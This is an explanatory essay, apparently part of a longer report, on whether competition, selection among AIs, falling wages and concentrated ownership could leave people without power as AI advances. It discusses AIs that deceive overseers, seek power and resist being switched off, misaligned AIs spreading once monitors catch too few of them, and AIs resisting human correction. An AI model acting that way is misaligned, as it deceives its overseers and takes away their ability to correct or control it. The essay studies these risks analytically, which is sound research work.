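This is a better answer to Christiano than Critch's. Christiano asked how the goal of benefiting shareholders could disappear if all the machines had it, but perhaps no one ever gave it to them. If the board tells an AI chief executive to maximise the share price, the more faithfully the AI obeys, the more thoroughly it will do all three of these things. A human chief executive given the same instruction may hold back, out of shame or because their own children drink the water.

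That doesn't lead all the way to Critch's ending, though. Companies have long tried to raise their share prices, and their shareholders have mostly grown richer, because laws limit the worst of the harm and dividends are worth a lot. For shareholders to end up destitute, the harm would have to outgrow the dividends, and shareholders would have to keep giving the same instruction even though they could change it. An investment fund that owns shares in every airline already has a reason to tell each of them not to destroy the others, and an AI that obeys its owners would follow that instruction.

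### What it costs to look after people

If obedient companies do pay their owners, competition might still punish them for it, because money that goes to people is money that the company can't reinvest. Suppose two groups of companies earn the same return. One reinvests everything. The other pays a fraction *c* of its wealth to people each year and reinvests the rest. The paying group's wealth, divided by its rival's, then changes as follows:

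*ratio after t years = starting ratio × e^(−ct)*

The rate of return doesn't affect the groups' relative wealth because both earn it. If the paying group starts with 90% of all wealth and pays out 1% a year, its rival catches up after about 220 years. At 5%, it takes about 44 years. After twice as long, the rival has 90%. A group that keeps paying out a constant fraction of its wealth eventually loses, however small the fraction.

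But people do not need a constant fraction of a growing economy. Suppose the group instead pays a fixed amount each year, equal to 1% of its initial wealth, and earns a 30% return. It can fund these payments forever by setting aside about 3.3% of its initial wealth, since 30% of 3.3% is 1%. The rest grows as fast as its rival's wealth, so the group's lead falls from 9:1 to 8.7:1 and stays there.

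| Yearly payout to people | Return | What happens to a 9 to 1 lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of current wealth | Any | Gone after about 220 years |
| 5% of current wealth | Any | Gone after about 44 years |
| 1% of initial wealth | 30% | Settles at 8.7 to 1 |
| 1% of initial wealth, rising by 10% a year | 30% | Settles at about 8.6 to 1 |
| 1% of initial wealth | 3% | Settles at 6 to 1 |

Years before the exchange with Critch, Shulman had made a similar argument about two imagined civilisations spreading through space, one that wants to fill star systems with happy lives and one that wants only to expand. The first can send out probes almost as fast as the second if it waits to create the happy lives until it has claimed the territory. The extra instructions might take up a billionth of the data a probe has to store and slow it by a trillionth, so that after ten billion light years it would be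 a hundredth of a light year behind. Robin Hanson agreed but said the plan takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming a probe to be patient is easier than finding a patient human.

Christiano used this argument against Critch and added his own example. He estimated that if everyone else saved 99% of their income and he saved 95%, his share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. The fall is closer to a third, which helps his case. He also pointed out that taxes usually move much more than this from people who save a lot to people who save little. On these numbers, companies that care only about growth would eventually win, but so slowly that almost any other factor would matter more.

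The argument is weakest where it assumes that a decent life will keep costing about the same. Food takes land and heating takes energy, and companies that want both for their machines may bid up the prices. If the cost of living rises by 10% a year while wealth grows by 30%, people remain cheap to support, as the table shows. If it rises as fast as wealth, the fixed payment has to become a constant fraction of wealth, and the 220-year countdown starts again.

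### A faster rival in the early years

Critch agreed that supporting people would cost very little in the long run, but worried about the period when several powers are developing advanced AI at once. A company that ignores human values might then grow faster for reasons unrelated to dividends, and its lead might be decisive.

By the same arithmetic, a gap in growth rates has the same effect as a very large payout. With continuous compounding, if the ruthless group grows 30 percentage points a year faster, the careful group's 9 to 1 lead disappears in a little over seven years. If the growth rates become equal after two years, the careful group still leads by about 4.9 to 1. So Critch's worry applies only if a large gap in growth rates lasts for years.

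In reply to a question from Christiano, Critch described two cultures with advanced AI that both want to preserve human values. In one of them, a subculture starts to put business efficiency first, so gradually that no leader sees a reason to negotiate limits. Its automated companies make the whole culture more productive and eventually a threat to the other. By then the first culture's leaders can't control the subculture, so the other culture lets a similar one grow. The AIs obey the members of these subcultures throughout, but the members themselves have stopped caring whether humanity survives. In the end the members lose control too.

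Christiano still wanted to know why the subculture would grow faster, since people who care about human flourishing can also build efficient companies and invest the profits to gain influence. If the subculture gets ahead by deploying AIs that do not obey, the cause is misalignment again, and if it does so by saving more, the effect is tiny. He also mentioned a possibility he credited to Wei Dai, that groups whose members all want the same thing may coordinate better, for instance by sharing research freely instead of haggling over it.

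Critch argued from this that the parts of each culture that maximise production would cooperate across borders and overwhelm the cultures that created them. Christiano answered that an American widget maker that gives its know-how to Chinese widget makers does worse than one that sells it, so competition weeds out the company that gives it away. Critch replied that two monopolies might charge each other less if both gained from it, and planned to write a new post to clear up the confusion.

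Christiano's argument is stronger than Critch's. Companies that sell to each other at a price that suits both are just trading, and they would do so whatever their owners valued. Critch's argument requires companies that compete ruthlessly with everyone but also make sacrifices for one another, and he never explains why the market would produce them.

A more ordinary way for a company to grow faster is to save money by pushing costs onto outsiders, as the wholesaler did when it stopped checking its orders. Critch's story includes this but does not single it out. The advantage lasts as long as the law allows it, and it does not require either company's AI to disobey. The savings can be much larger than the cost of a modest payment to people.

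### Selection among AIs

The discussion so far has assumed that AIs' goals stay fixed while their owners compete. But competition also affects which AIs people keep, copy and build upon. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that this is natural selection, which operates wherever things vary, pass on their traits and differ in how well they spread. Companies will adapt AI agents to different tasks and give them different rules, then copy the designs that perform well and drop the others. An AI generation might eventually take minutes, compared with decades for a human one, so selection could change AIs far faster than it changes animals.

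Hendrycks imagines agents with goals such as "plan a new marketing campaign" and rules that limit how they may pursue them. A responsible company tells its agent never to break the law, and a less responsible one tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options. Suppose it finds an illegal deal worth $1 million, with a 5% chance of a $10 million fine. The fine costs $500,000 on average, so the company expects to make $500,000 that its law-abiding competitor gives up. The agent may rarely break the law, but over many such chances its company grows faster, and other companies copy the agent. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AIs will be selfish even if some developers succeed in building altruistic ones.

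Both agents in this example obey their owners, but their instructions differ, and competition spreads the worse instructions. The example therefore shows aligned AIs pushing society somewhere most people don't want to go. The advantage disappears if the chance of a fine doubles to 10%, because the deal then gains nothing on average.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks' argument, uses an unusually broad definition of "selfish" that covers any trait that expands AIs' influence at the expense of humans. This definition includes an AI manager that lays off thousands of workers, an AI that helps people develop more intelligent systems that are harder to interpret, and accounting software that replaces bookkeepers. An AI can therefore be selfish while doing exactly what it has been told.

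The broad definition makes the conclusion easier to reach, but less frightening. Hendrycks also expects the winning AIs to deceive their overseers, seek power for themselves and resist being switched off. Competition could plausibly favour AIs that take advantage of outsiders, because their owners gain from it. But owners will get rid of an AI if they notice it taking advantage of them. Hendrycks' more alarming prediction therefore depends on owners not noticing, which is also what goes wrong in Christiano's story about factories and investments.

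Exact copying offers some protection, because an AI's goals need not drift even after a billion copies. Living things mutate because reproduction introduces errors, while computers can compare copies and correct the errors, as Shulman noted about his space probes. But most of the variation Hendrycks has in mind comes from people who change an AI on purpose, and later from AIs that design their successors, and error correction doesn't prevent these deliberate changes.

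### The tipping point

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, worked out when such selection would succeed. The result comes from a larger model of bargaining between people and AI, but it needs only a few quantities. An aligned AI leaves people a share *x* of the resources it controls, and a misaligned one leaves them nothing. Monitors catch a misaligned AI with probability *q* and take away a fraction *s* of its resources. Each kind of AI then spreads in proportion to what it keeps:

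*aligned AI keeps 1 − x*

*misaligned AI keeps 1 − sq, on average*

Misaligned AIs spread whenever the expected penalty, *sq*, is less than *x*, the share that aligned AIs leave people. Suppose *x* is 10%, so aligned AIs keep 90%. If monitors catch 40% of misaligned AIs and take half of what they have, the expected penalty is 20%. Misaligned AIs then keep 80% on average and die out. If monitors catch only 10%, the expected penalty is 5%, so misaligned AIs keep 95% on average and displace the aligned ones.

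Mohseni uses "aligned" to mean that an AI cares about people in general, not that it obeys its owner. If AIs remain tools that do as they are told, their owners decide how much to leave for other people. The equivalent of the "misaligned AI" is then a company whose owners keep everything for themselves, and selection still favours such owners unless someone penalises them.

The monitors may themselves be AIs. Suppose that misaligned ones never report anyone, so monitoring weakens as they spread. If misaligned AIs make up a fraction *z* of the population, the chance of catching one falls from its initial value *q₀* to *q₀(1 − z)*. There is then a tipping point:

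*z = 1 − x ÷ (s × q₀)*

In the example, that is 1 − 0.10 ÷ 0.20, or 50%. When 30% of the AIs are misaligned, monitors catch 28% of them, the expected penalty is 14%, and their numbers shrink. When 60% are misaligned, monitors catch 16%, the penalty is 8%, and they spread until no aligned AIs remain.

The tipping point can also move while the population stays the same. If more capable AIs are better at hiding what they do, and the initial detection rate falls from 40% to 25%, the tipping point drops from 50% to 20%. A population with 30% misaligned AIs would then go from getting safer to getting worse. Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they monitor. This would remove this feedback, but it wouldn't make the AIs easier to catch.

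The condition gives the direction of change but not its speed. Suppose there are no penalties, aligned AIs leave people 10%, and everyone earns a 30% return on what they keep. Misaligned AIs then gain on aligned ones by only about 3% a year, and take about 150 years to grow from 1% of the population to half. This is the slow victory that Christiano described. The shift could be much quicker if AIs spread because companies switch to whichever one performs best, since a company can change its software in months. The outcome would then depend on whether an AI that leaves nothing to people also looks better to the companies choosing it.

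The model also assumes that aligned AIs keep leaving people the same share, which was the case in the table above that needed a larger penalty. If people need only a fixed amount, their share falls as the economy grows, and a smaller penalty protects it. With a share of 1% instead of 10%, the tipping point in the first example rises from 50% to 95%. Mohseni grants that growth lets people be satisfied with a smaller share of resources, but replies that an AI that does not care about them still has no reason to provide it. People also need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce those needs only so far. Both points are right. Growth lowers the penalty needed to protect people, but somebody still has to impose it.

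Even AIs that all care about people to some degree may leave helping them to one another. Each benefits, by its own standards, when another gives to people, so in Mohseni's model an AI gives only after every AI that cares more has given all it has. The generous AIs therefore grow more slowly than the rest. If any AI with resources cares too little, people's share eventually falls to or below the level that leaves them no better off than before AI, even if another AI is very well aligned. If all the AIs care equally, one possible outcome is that each gives the same fraction and people's share holds steady.

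A simulation combined these effects with AIs that become steadily more capable and less reliant on people. At the start, four-fifths of the AIs scored at least 0.99 out of 1 for alignment, and only 1% scored zero. With no selection among them, average human welfare fell below its pre-AI level three-quarters of the way along this path. The fall came 68% of the way along with slow selection, 49% with medium selection and 29% with fast selection. The path has no dates, and Mohseni chose the numbers to illustrate the model, so the results don't predict when this might happen. They show that a population that begins almost entirely well aligned can deteriorate early if selection is fast and detection gets worse as AIs improve. People did well for longer when detection stayed equally good.

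### Who does the selecting

Natural selection may be the wrong comparison, because developers and customers choose which AIs survive. Boudry and Friederich (2025), whom Mohseni cites on this point, argue that AI development is more like domestication, the process by which people bred wolves into useful dogs. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly argues that natural selection favours organisms that look after themselves and their offspring, whereas people select AI for being useful. On this view, nothing in the process would make AIs want power, and they are more likely to turn out submissive, even sycophantic.

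Mohseni's model can accommodate this because it counts any loss a misaligned AI suffers as a penalty, including when a developer retires it or a customer leaves. People who make the domestication argument are in effect claiming that the expected penalty is high. They are probably right about harm that the customer can see. Just as farmers do not breed from a bull that attacks them, a company will not keep an agent that steals from it.

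However, a sycophantic AI may not serve people well. Christiano's argument against Critch relied on a chief executive that would warn the board about trouble ahead, and an AI selected for pleasing people may be the least likely to do so. If customers can judge only by results, they will select AIs whose results look good. Dog breeders have made a similar mistake by breeding for flat faces, which owners like but which make it hard for the dogs to breathe.

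Breeders also select for what they themselves want. Customers who would leave an AI that cheats them may stay with one that cheats somebody else, especially if it is cheap. So the domestication analogy supports Christiano's claim that AIs could keep serving their owners, but it gives people who own nothing and buy little much less reason to expect that AIs will serve them.

It also protects people only while they do the choosing, and AI agents take over that role once they pick suppliers, hire other agents and design their successors.

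## What human work is worth when AIs compete

Even an AI that cared nothing about people would have a reason to treat them well if it needed their work. Mohseni finds versions of this hope among economists, legal scholars and heads of AI companies. It doesn't depend on AIs obeying anyone, so it could hold even if AI agents did most of the buying and hiring. But human work would have to be worth at least what it costs to keep a person alive and reasonably well off.

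### Why a worse worker can still find a job

The usual argument for hoping that human work will stay valuable is *comparative advantage*, the principle that a job should go to whoever gives up least by doing it, even if someone else would do it better. The economics writer Noah Smith applied it to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024).

In Smith's example, a certain amount of computing can run an AI doctor for a one-hour appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor's appointment is worth $200. The same computing could instead run an AI electrical engineer whose work is worth $2,000. Suppose the human doctor could also do an hour of engineering, worth $50.

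| Who does what | AI's work | Human's work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI sees the patient, human does the engineering | $1,000 | $50 | $1,050 |
| AI does the engineering, human sees the patient | $2,000 | $200 | $2,200 |

The AI is better at both jobs, but the total is more than twice as high when the human sees the patient. This works only because computing is limited, since an AI with unlimited computing would do both jobs.

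Smith argues that demand for computing power will always exceed supply. More AI makes society richer, and a richer society finds more uses for AI, so computing power will always have a more valuable use than replacing a doctor. The doctor might even get a large raise, because if income per head reached $10 million, few people would hesitate to pay $2,000 for an appointment.

But the AI also limits what the doctor can charge. It can provide an equally good appointment with a fifth of the computing, and that fifth could earn $400 in engineering, so patients will switch to the AI if the doctor charges more than $400. Suppose computing then becomes so plentiful that the good engineering projects run out, and the next best use of the full amount of computing earns only $500. A fifth of it now costs $100, so the doctor can still find work, but for at most half the original fee.

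*Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* makes the general objection that we can't use comparative advantage to predict wages, the number of jobs or who gets the gains. Smith's optimism about pay therefore also depends on the claim that the value of a unit of computing keeps rising no matter how much computing there is.

### When AI wants what people need

Smith grants an important exception. A shortage of chips protects human workers because people don't need chips to live, but people and data centres both need energy and land. If companies could easily turn energy into more computing, they might bid the price of energy so high that people could not afford fuel or food.

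Say a worker earns $100 a day and lives on food, heat and housing that cost $80. If data centres bid up the price of land and energy until those necessities cost $150, the worker can no longer live on the wage, even though the work is worth as much as before. Similarly, horses could still pull things after the car arrived, but they took up city land and human care that people could use more profitably for something else.

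Smith doubts that it would come to this. Chip factories are very expensive, and by a rule of thumb called Rock's Law their cost doubles every four years, so energy is far from the only limit on computing. Governments would also probably step in before people starved. Smith reposted the essay in 2026 and described it as an argument for some limit on data centres, so that AI never takes too much of the land and energy that people need. That position is sensible, but it differs from the hope that people will stay needed, because a law that reserves energy for people would protect them whether or not anyone wanted their work.

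### How wages can rise and then collapse

Comparative advantage doesn't determine how much workers would earn, so economists have built models to work that out. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task people can. They divide all work into tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Machines first take over the tasks that need the least computing. In those tasks, a worker and a unit of machinery are interchangeable. Tasks also depend on one another, so a shortage of one holds back the rest.

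Automation raises wages at first. Machines do more of the work, people concentrate on what machines can't do, and that remaining work is what limits output. Eventually so few human tasks are left that there are more than enough people to do them. The surplus workers have to compete with machines, and they earn what a machine would earn for the same work. Since any of them could replace someone in the remaining human tasks, pay falls to that level everywhere. This happens when:

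*share of tasks that machines can do = machines ÷ (machines + workers)*

With ten units of machinery per worker, the turning point is 10 ÷ 11, or about 91%. The table below applies Korinek and Suh's formula to this case, assuming a fixed stock of machines and tasks that depend heavily on one another. Output and wages both start at 1.

| Tasks that machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
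| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | Almost 100% |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
| 87% | 10.4 | 4.4 | 43% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Wages rise nearly sevenfold, then fall by about 85% as the share of tasks automated goes from 83% to 91%. At 80%, workers would have had the highest wages in history and little warning of the fall. The drop is gentler when tasks depend less on one another.

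Investment can postpone the collapse in wages. With 100 units of machinery per worker, the turning point moves from 91% to 99%, so wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. It can keep up forever if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines. But if human tasks have a maximum complexity, as the finite capacity of the brain suggests, machines will eventually be able to do them all. Wages then fall to what a machine earns, and investment can't restore them.

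Korinek and Suh simulated full automation after 20 years and after five, a range they took from a 2023 estimate by Geoffrey Hinton. Output grew about ten times faster than under business as usual, and wages collapsed. In another simulation, AI automated many tasks quickly but left a long tail of hard ones. Wages again collapsed, but they recovered once investment caught up.

A society could also keep such a tail deliberately by reserving jobs such as priest and judge for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and find that enough of them would keep wages growing. They also find that slowing automation could help workers a great deal but would sacrifice a growing fraction of output. A national law would impose this cost on every firm in the country, so firms that complied would not lose business to domestic rivals, but they could still lose it to foreign ones.

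### A good wage and a vanishing share

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, modeled where such an economy ends up, assuming that AI can do any kind of work given enough computing and that the supply of computing grows without limit. The model separates "bottleneck" work, which the economy needs more of to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which it doesn't. Bottleneck work includes producing food and energy, while supplementary work might include hospitality, crafts and literature.

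Machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work, because growth would stall if any of it depended on a fixed number of people. This is compatible with comparative advantage, which doesn't require each side to specialise completely. People may keep some supplementary work, but only because their wages are too low to make it worth automating. In either kind of work, the computing that would replace a worker limits the wage:

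*highest wage = value of a unit of computing × units needed to replace the worker*

Suppose replacing an accountant takes 1,000 units of computing a year, and each unit is worth $50. The accountant then earns $50,000. If the economy produces $100,000 per worker, this wage is half of output per worker. If output grows to $10 million per worker while the amount of computing needed and its value per unit stay the same, the accountant still earns $50,000, but this is now 0.5% of output per worker.

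Restrepo asks whether a patient would insist on a human therapist if an AI matched the best therapists in the world, knew the patient perfectly and was available at any hour. If enough computing can make up for the lack of a human touch, such jobs can be automated, even if the amount needed is large. Some people would surely still insist on a human, as they insist on handmade furniture, but Restrepo's model doesn't allow for customers who want a human at any price.

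Restrepo puts the capacity of all the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations a second, and that of a human brain at about 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. At the lower figure for the brain, eight billion brains have about 80,000 times the capacity of today's computers. If computing capacity doubled every year, it would match that of human brains in about 16 years. In Restrepo's model, once machines do all the bottleneck work, the labour share can't exceed people's share of the combined capacity of brains and computers. It would therefore be at most 50% when computers caught up, and about 0.1% ten years later. But an AI may need far less computing than a brain to do the same job. If it needed a thousandth as much, machines would catch up in a little over six years.

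### Whether workers end up poorer

Restrepo also finds that total wages would never fall below their level before AGI. To show this, Restrepo imagines a zone without AGI, where a representative group of people live and work as they did before and produce as much as they used to. If their labour were worth less than that in the rest of the economy, moving them to the zone would raise total output.

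Restrepo's result is compatible with the collapse that Korinek and Suh describe, because the two results have different starting points. Restrepo compares the future with an economy that has no computing. In the table above, wages also end no lower than they were before any automation, but they end 85% below their peak. Today's workers already use many machines, so they could lose much of what they earn now without contradicting either result. The guarantee also covers only the sum of wages, so some workers could lose heavily while others gained.

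The zone would also need land and energy, and would have to compete with AI companies to buy them. Restrepo accepts that the argument then fails for wages alone, but expects the damage to be limited because AI would help expand the supply of both. Wages and income from land together would still rise, but people who own no land would get none of the income from it.

Wages during the transition depend on what limits automation. If computing is scarce, AI takes over each job gradually as it becomes worth the cost, and total wages rise throughout. If knowledge of how to automate a job is scarce, firms adopt each breakthrough immediately, and the affected workers' pay can drop suddenly. Smith's scarcity of computing therefore does protect workers during this period.

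It protects workers less in the long run. In Restrepo's basic model, the value of a unit of computing falls towards a floor as computing becomes abundant, which is the opposite of what Smith expects. A second version, in which AI also does scientific research, is closer to Smith's view. Better technology makes each unit of computing more productive, and the model's equations imply that wages rise too. For example, computing might grow by 20% a year, technology and wages by 10%, and output by 30%. Workers would get richer while their share of output shrank by about 20% a year. People could live very well in such an economy but have almost no influence over what it makes, so they would be disempowered in relative terms but not in absolute terms.

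### Trading only with other people

If AIs stop buying from people, people might still trade with one another. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes conditions under which a group does best to buy nothing from a more capable one. In the paper's model, each group chooses what fraction of its money to spend with the other. Money that leaves a group comes back only when the other group buys something from it.

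Suppose AI products give people five times as much benefit per dollar as human ones. People as a group should then buy them only if the AIs spend more than a quarter of their money on human products. If the AIs spend just 10%, too little money returns to people, who are better off trading among themselves. In general, buying from the other group never makes a group better off unless it at least doubles the benefit per dollar.

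The model leaves out price changes, which would normally correct some of this. If AIs bought little from people, human products would become cheaper until AIs bought more. The model also treats people as one buyer. Each shopper actually gains from buying the better product and barely affects where the money ends up, so people would need an agreement or a trade barrier to keep their money among themselves. Even then, they would need land and energy.

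### The most an AI would pay

The wage models assume competitive markets in which everyone is paid what their work adds. People and AIs might instead bargain over how to divide resources, and the outcome would then depend on what each could do without the other. Mohseni's model, discussed earlier in the account of selection among AIs, is mainly about this kind of bargaining.

The AI's *independence*, written *θ* (theta), is the fraction of its full productivity that it would keep without people. It ranges from 0, where the AI can do nothing without them, to 1, where it loses nothing. As AI makes resources more productive, people need a smaller share of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI. If they can do ten times as much with the same land and energy, they need 10% of what they had, and if they can do 100 times as much, they need 1%.

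An AI that cares only about its own goal will pay people no more than their help is worth to it:

*largest share people can get by exchange = 1 − θ*

If *θ* = 0.95, the AI would produce 100 units from all the world's resources with people's help and 95 without it. If people need 10% of the resources to stay as well off as before, no deal can give them that, because the AI would be left with 90 units and would do better alone. If they need only 1%, the AI could keep up to 99 units, and both sides would gain from any deal that gives people between 1% and 5%.

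To get help from human workers, the AI must also leave people enough to sustain the schools, hospitals and functioning institutions those workers need. If that takes 8% of resources, the AI is left with 92 units and again does better alone, even though people would have been content with 1%.

Comparative advantage guarantees only that *θ* is below 1, meaning that people add something. For people to be as well off as before, what they add has to exceed what they need. This doesn't depend on how capable the AI is. If an AI became a thousand times more productive both with and without people, it would offer them the same share.

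People may get less than the limit. A single AI that bargains hard will give them only what keeps them working, or what they would have if talks broke down. If 0.5% keeps them working, they get only that, which is half of what they need in the more favourable case above. In one of Mohseni's illustrations, people needed a third of all resources, so exchange could have kept them as well off as before until the AI was 67% independent. They became worse off at about 34%, because the AI's bargaining power had grown.

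### Competition for people, and among them

Competition among AIs helps people here. Suppose several AIs want to work with the human population, which can work with only one. The winner produces 100 units before paying people, and the losers produce 95. Each AI will raise its offer until winning is no better than losing, which happens when people get 5% of the winner's output. People therefore get all of 1 − *θ*, whereas a single AI might have paid them a tenth of that.

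However many AIs bid for human work, people can get at most 1% when AIs are 99% independent of that work, and nothing when AIs are fully independent. Mohseni adds that AIs might not bid against one another if they are copies of one model or belong to one developer.

Competition among people, by contrast, lowers their pay. Suppose an AI company needs technicians to repair its power lines, the repairs are worth $1 billion a year to it, and technicians in two towns could do the work equally well. If one town asks for $500 million, the other can ask for $400 million, and they will keep undercutting each other until the winning town is no better off than it would be without the contract. Neither town gains from the company's complete dependence on human technicians. Dependence raises people's income only when the AI has no one else to turn to, for instance because the towns negotiate together.

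Most workers are easier to replace than the owners of a scarce input such as advanced chips. In another of Mohseni's calculations, 5% of people control what the AI needs. They stay at least as well off as before until the AI is 92% independent, even if it doesn't care about them at all. To do as well, everyone else needs the AI to care about them a great deal by the time it is 50% independent. This gap comes from assuming that the majority bargain from a weaker position and lose more if talks fail, which is plausible for ordinary workers who can undercut one another.

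People could also gain leverage by threatening to do damage. If they could destroy 6% of the AI's potential output when talks broke down, the most it would pay to avoid a breakdown would rise from 5% to 11%, enough to cover people's needs if those were 10%. Mohseni notes that the same damage becomes a smaller fraction of output as AI grows more capable. An AI that pays to avoid sabotage would also do better if there were no people, which makes such threats a poor basis for a lasting relationship.

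### What remains when people have no leverage

Once the AI needs nothing from people and has nothing to fear from them, they stay as well off as before only if it cares about them. Mohseni measures care on a scale from 0, for an AI that values only its own goal, to 1, for an AI that values only people's welfare. A fully independent AI must score at least:

*required care = (capability × share people need) ÷ (capability × share people need + 0.63)*

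The 0.63 is people's welfare before AI in the model's units, and capability is what the AI can produce from all resources. If people need 10% of the resources, the AI must score at least 0.94 when capability is 100 and at least 0.994 when it is 1,000. At the higher capability, the resources that people use could produce ten times as much of whatever the AI wants, so it has to care more about people to leave them those resources.

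This drift towards perfect alignment depends on Mohseni's premise of insatiable goals. As the AI becomes more capable, the value it gets from extra resources has to grow without limit compared with the value people get from them. An AI whose goal is to make as many computer chips as possible fits the premise, but one whose goal is to run a port well doesn't, because after a point more land would not improve the port. Growth can also offset the drift. If the share people need falls from 10% to 1% while capability rises from 100 to 1,000, the required score stays at 0.94.

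Assuming insatiable goals makes a large difference to the results. Mohseni ran the model with thousands of combinations of assumptions. Among those in which the AI was highly independent, bargained hard and could make people suffer badly from a breakdown, the median score required was 0.98 with insatiable goals and 0.51 without them. Only the tendency towards 1 holds in any units. The exact scores depend on the units chosen for human welfare and AI output, so engineers could not use them as test targets.

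An AI that doesn't need people may leave them alone if its goals are limited, and they would then lose nothing. Mohseni accepts this for people who want only food, comfort and other consumption. But people may also want to be able to correct the AI, and an AI with any goal of its own has some reason to resist correction. The better their oversight works, the more the AI has to care about them to accept it. People who want to keep control therefore need even an AI with very limited goals to be somewhat aligned with them.

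### What employment figures show so far

The American labour share was at a record low by the second quarter of 2026. On a different measure, Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that pay and benefits made up less than half of gross domestic income in the third quarter. The year could be the only one since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

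Most of the fall in workers' share of income came before AI agents did much paid work, so AI can't have caused it. *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that economists disagree about how much of the decline is due to weaker bargaining power, automation or changes in how statisticians record business income. The economist Gregory Daco, cited in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), thinks even the recent gains in productivity predate AI.

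By Smith's figures, the median American's income, adjusted for inflation, rose by about 50% between 1974 and 2022, while the labour share drifted down. This is a mild version of the split between wages and the labour share that Restrepo predicts. A stable labour share would not be very reassuring either, since in the example based on Korinek and Suh it is still 91% when machines can do 80% of tasks.

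Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, saw "relatively little displacement" of workers by November 2026 and some evidence that AI was adding jobs. He also saw signs that in some sectors AI was replacing workers, especially younger and less experienced ones.

According to Reuters, Barr thought the outcome would depend heavily on whether AI companies keep competing. If they do, AI might become cheap enough for small businesses to thrive, and many people could share the gains. If a handful of companies win, most of the gains could go to their owners. But the cheaper AI becomes, the less employers will pay workers whom AI could replace, so competition among AI companies could help people as customers and hurt them as workers.

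Pay could also fall well before machines can do everything. Machines might still be unable to do the work of plumbers and nurses, but wages in those jobs could drop if millions of former office workers retrained for them.

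## Whether ownership and law would keep people in control

People who can no longer earn a living from work could still live on income from what they own. Retirees already live on rent, dividends and interest, and courts protect their savings even though few of them could defend those savings by force. If people own the land, factories and computers, and AIs run these for them, wages could fall to nothing without anyone going hungry. Owners would also keep some control over what the economy makes, because they could choose how to spend their income and dismiss managers who served them badly. This is the best answer to the worry that people will lose power once their work loses its value.

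### Retiring among robots

Robin Hanson defended this view in *Prefer Law To Values* (2009). Two dozen experts at a workshop had mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values, and Hanson thought they had overlooked the greater importance of law. He compared humans living among far more capable robots to people choosing a country to retire in, who look for cheap goods, pleasant company and safety from theft, and hardly care how the locals answer surveys about their values. With no useful skills to offer, humans would mostly need the robots to respect their property. Hanson expected the universe to be so rich that their "retirement income" would buy a comfortable place in it, if not a central one.

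The main condition is that robots use the same law among themselves as with people. If robots had their own courts, they could abolish the courts that protect people and lose nothing. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson added that trade, contracts, law and treaties already keep the peace among people who look, talk and act differently. Robots would need to be similar enough to us to use these methods, but would not need to share our goals.

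Bryan Caplan, who found Hanson's future comforting, still wrote at Econlib (2016) that the retirement argument is a much weaker answer to the *Terminator* scenario than it looks. Even if the argument is right, people who retire abroad usually can't vote there, so Hanson's retirees would have little say in the world around them.

### Who would own the capital

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ask what happens to inequality when capital does all the work. Today, capital needs workers to use it, and a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. So when the rich save more, the extra capital earns less and makes workers more valuable, which limits inequality. Once robots can replace the workers, extra capital stays useful and almost all income goes to its owners. Trammell and Patel conclude that the economist Thomas Piketty,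 who argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate over generations, was wrong about the past but is probably right about the future.

They give figures for who owned American stocks in 2023. The last column of the table below shows what each household would receive if all income came from those stocks and averaged $100,000 per household.

| Households by wealth | Share of stocks | Income per household |
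|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% | $5.4 million |
| Next 9% | 39% | $433,000 |
| Next 40% | 6% | $15,000 |
| Poorest 50% | 1% | $2,000 |

If the economy grew 50-fold, the average household in the poorest half would receive $100,000, which would be a good income as long as prices did not rise much. But the 42% of Americans who own no stocks would still receive nothing from them.

Economists measure income inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has all of it. The coefficient for American income is now 0.42 before redistribution. Trammell and Patel think full automation could push it to something like 0.95, far above the highest recorded for any country, South Africa's 0.63 in 2014. Owning a house would not help poorer Americans much. Houses make up about half of their wealth, but a cheap house contributes nothing to making chips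 or robots.

The gap could then keep growing, because the rich tend to save more and can buy into private companies that small savers can't. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. If a large fund earned 30% a year and a small saver earned 25%, the ratio of the fund's wealth to the saver's would grow sevenfold in 50 years. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes a milder version in which everyone has equally good AI advisers and earns the same return. The distribution of wealth then freezes with early shareholders in AI companies far ahead and, as in the first version, nobody can work their way up any more.

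The same applies to countries. Poor countries have been catching up by importing machinery and know-how that make better use of their workers. Trammell and Patel expect that if robots make those workers unnecessary, each country's income will depend roughly on how much capital it started with. Ownership would then offer little protection to most of the world's people unless somebody redistributed it.

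### Whether owners would keep their share

Trammell and Patel expect today's rich and their heirs to end up with nearly everything. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* objected in a comment on their essay that AIs would end up with it instead, citing Beren Millidge's argument in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024).

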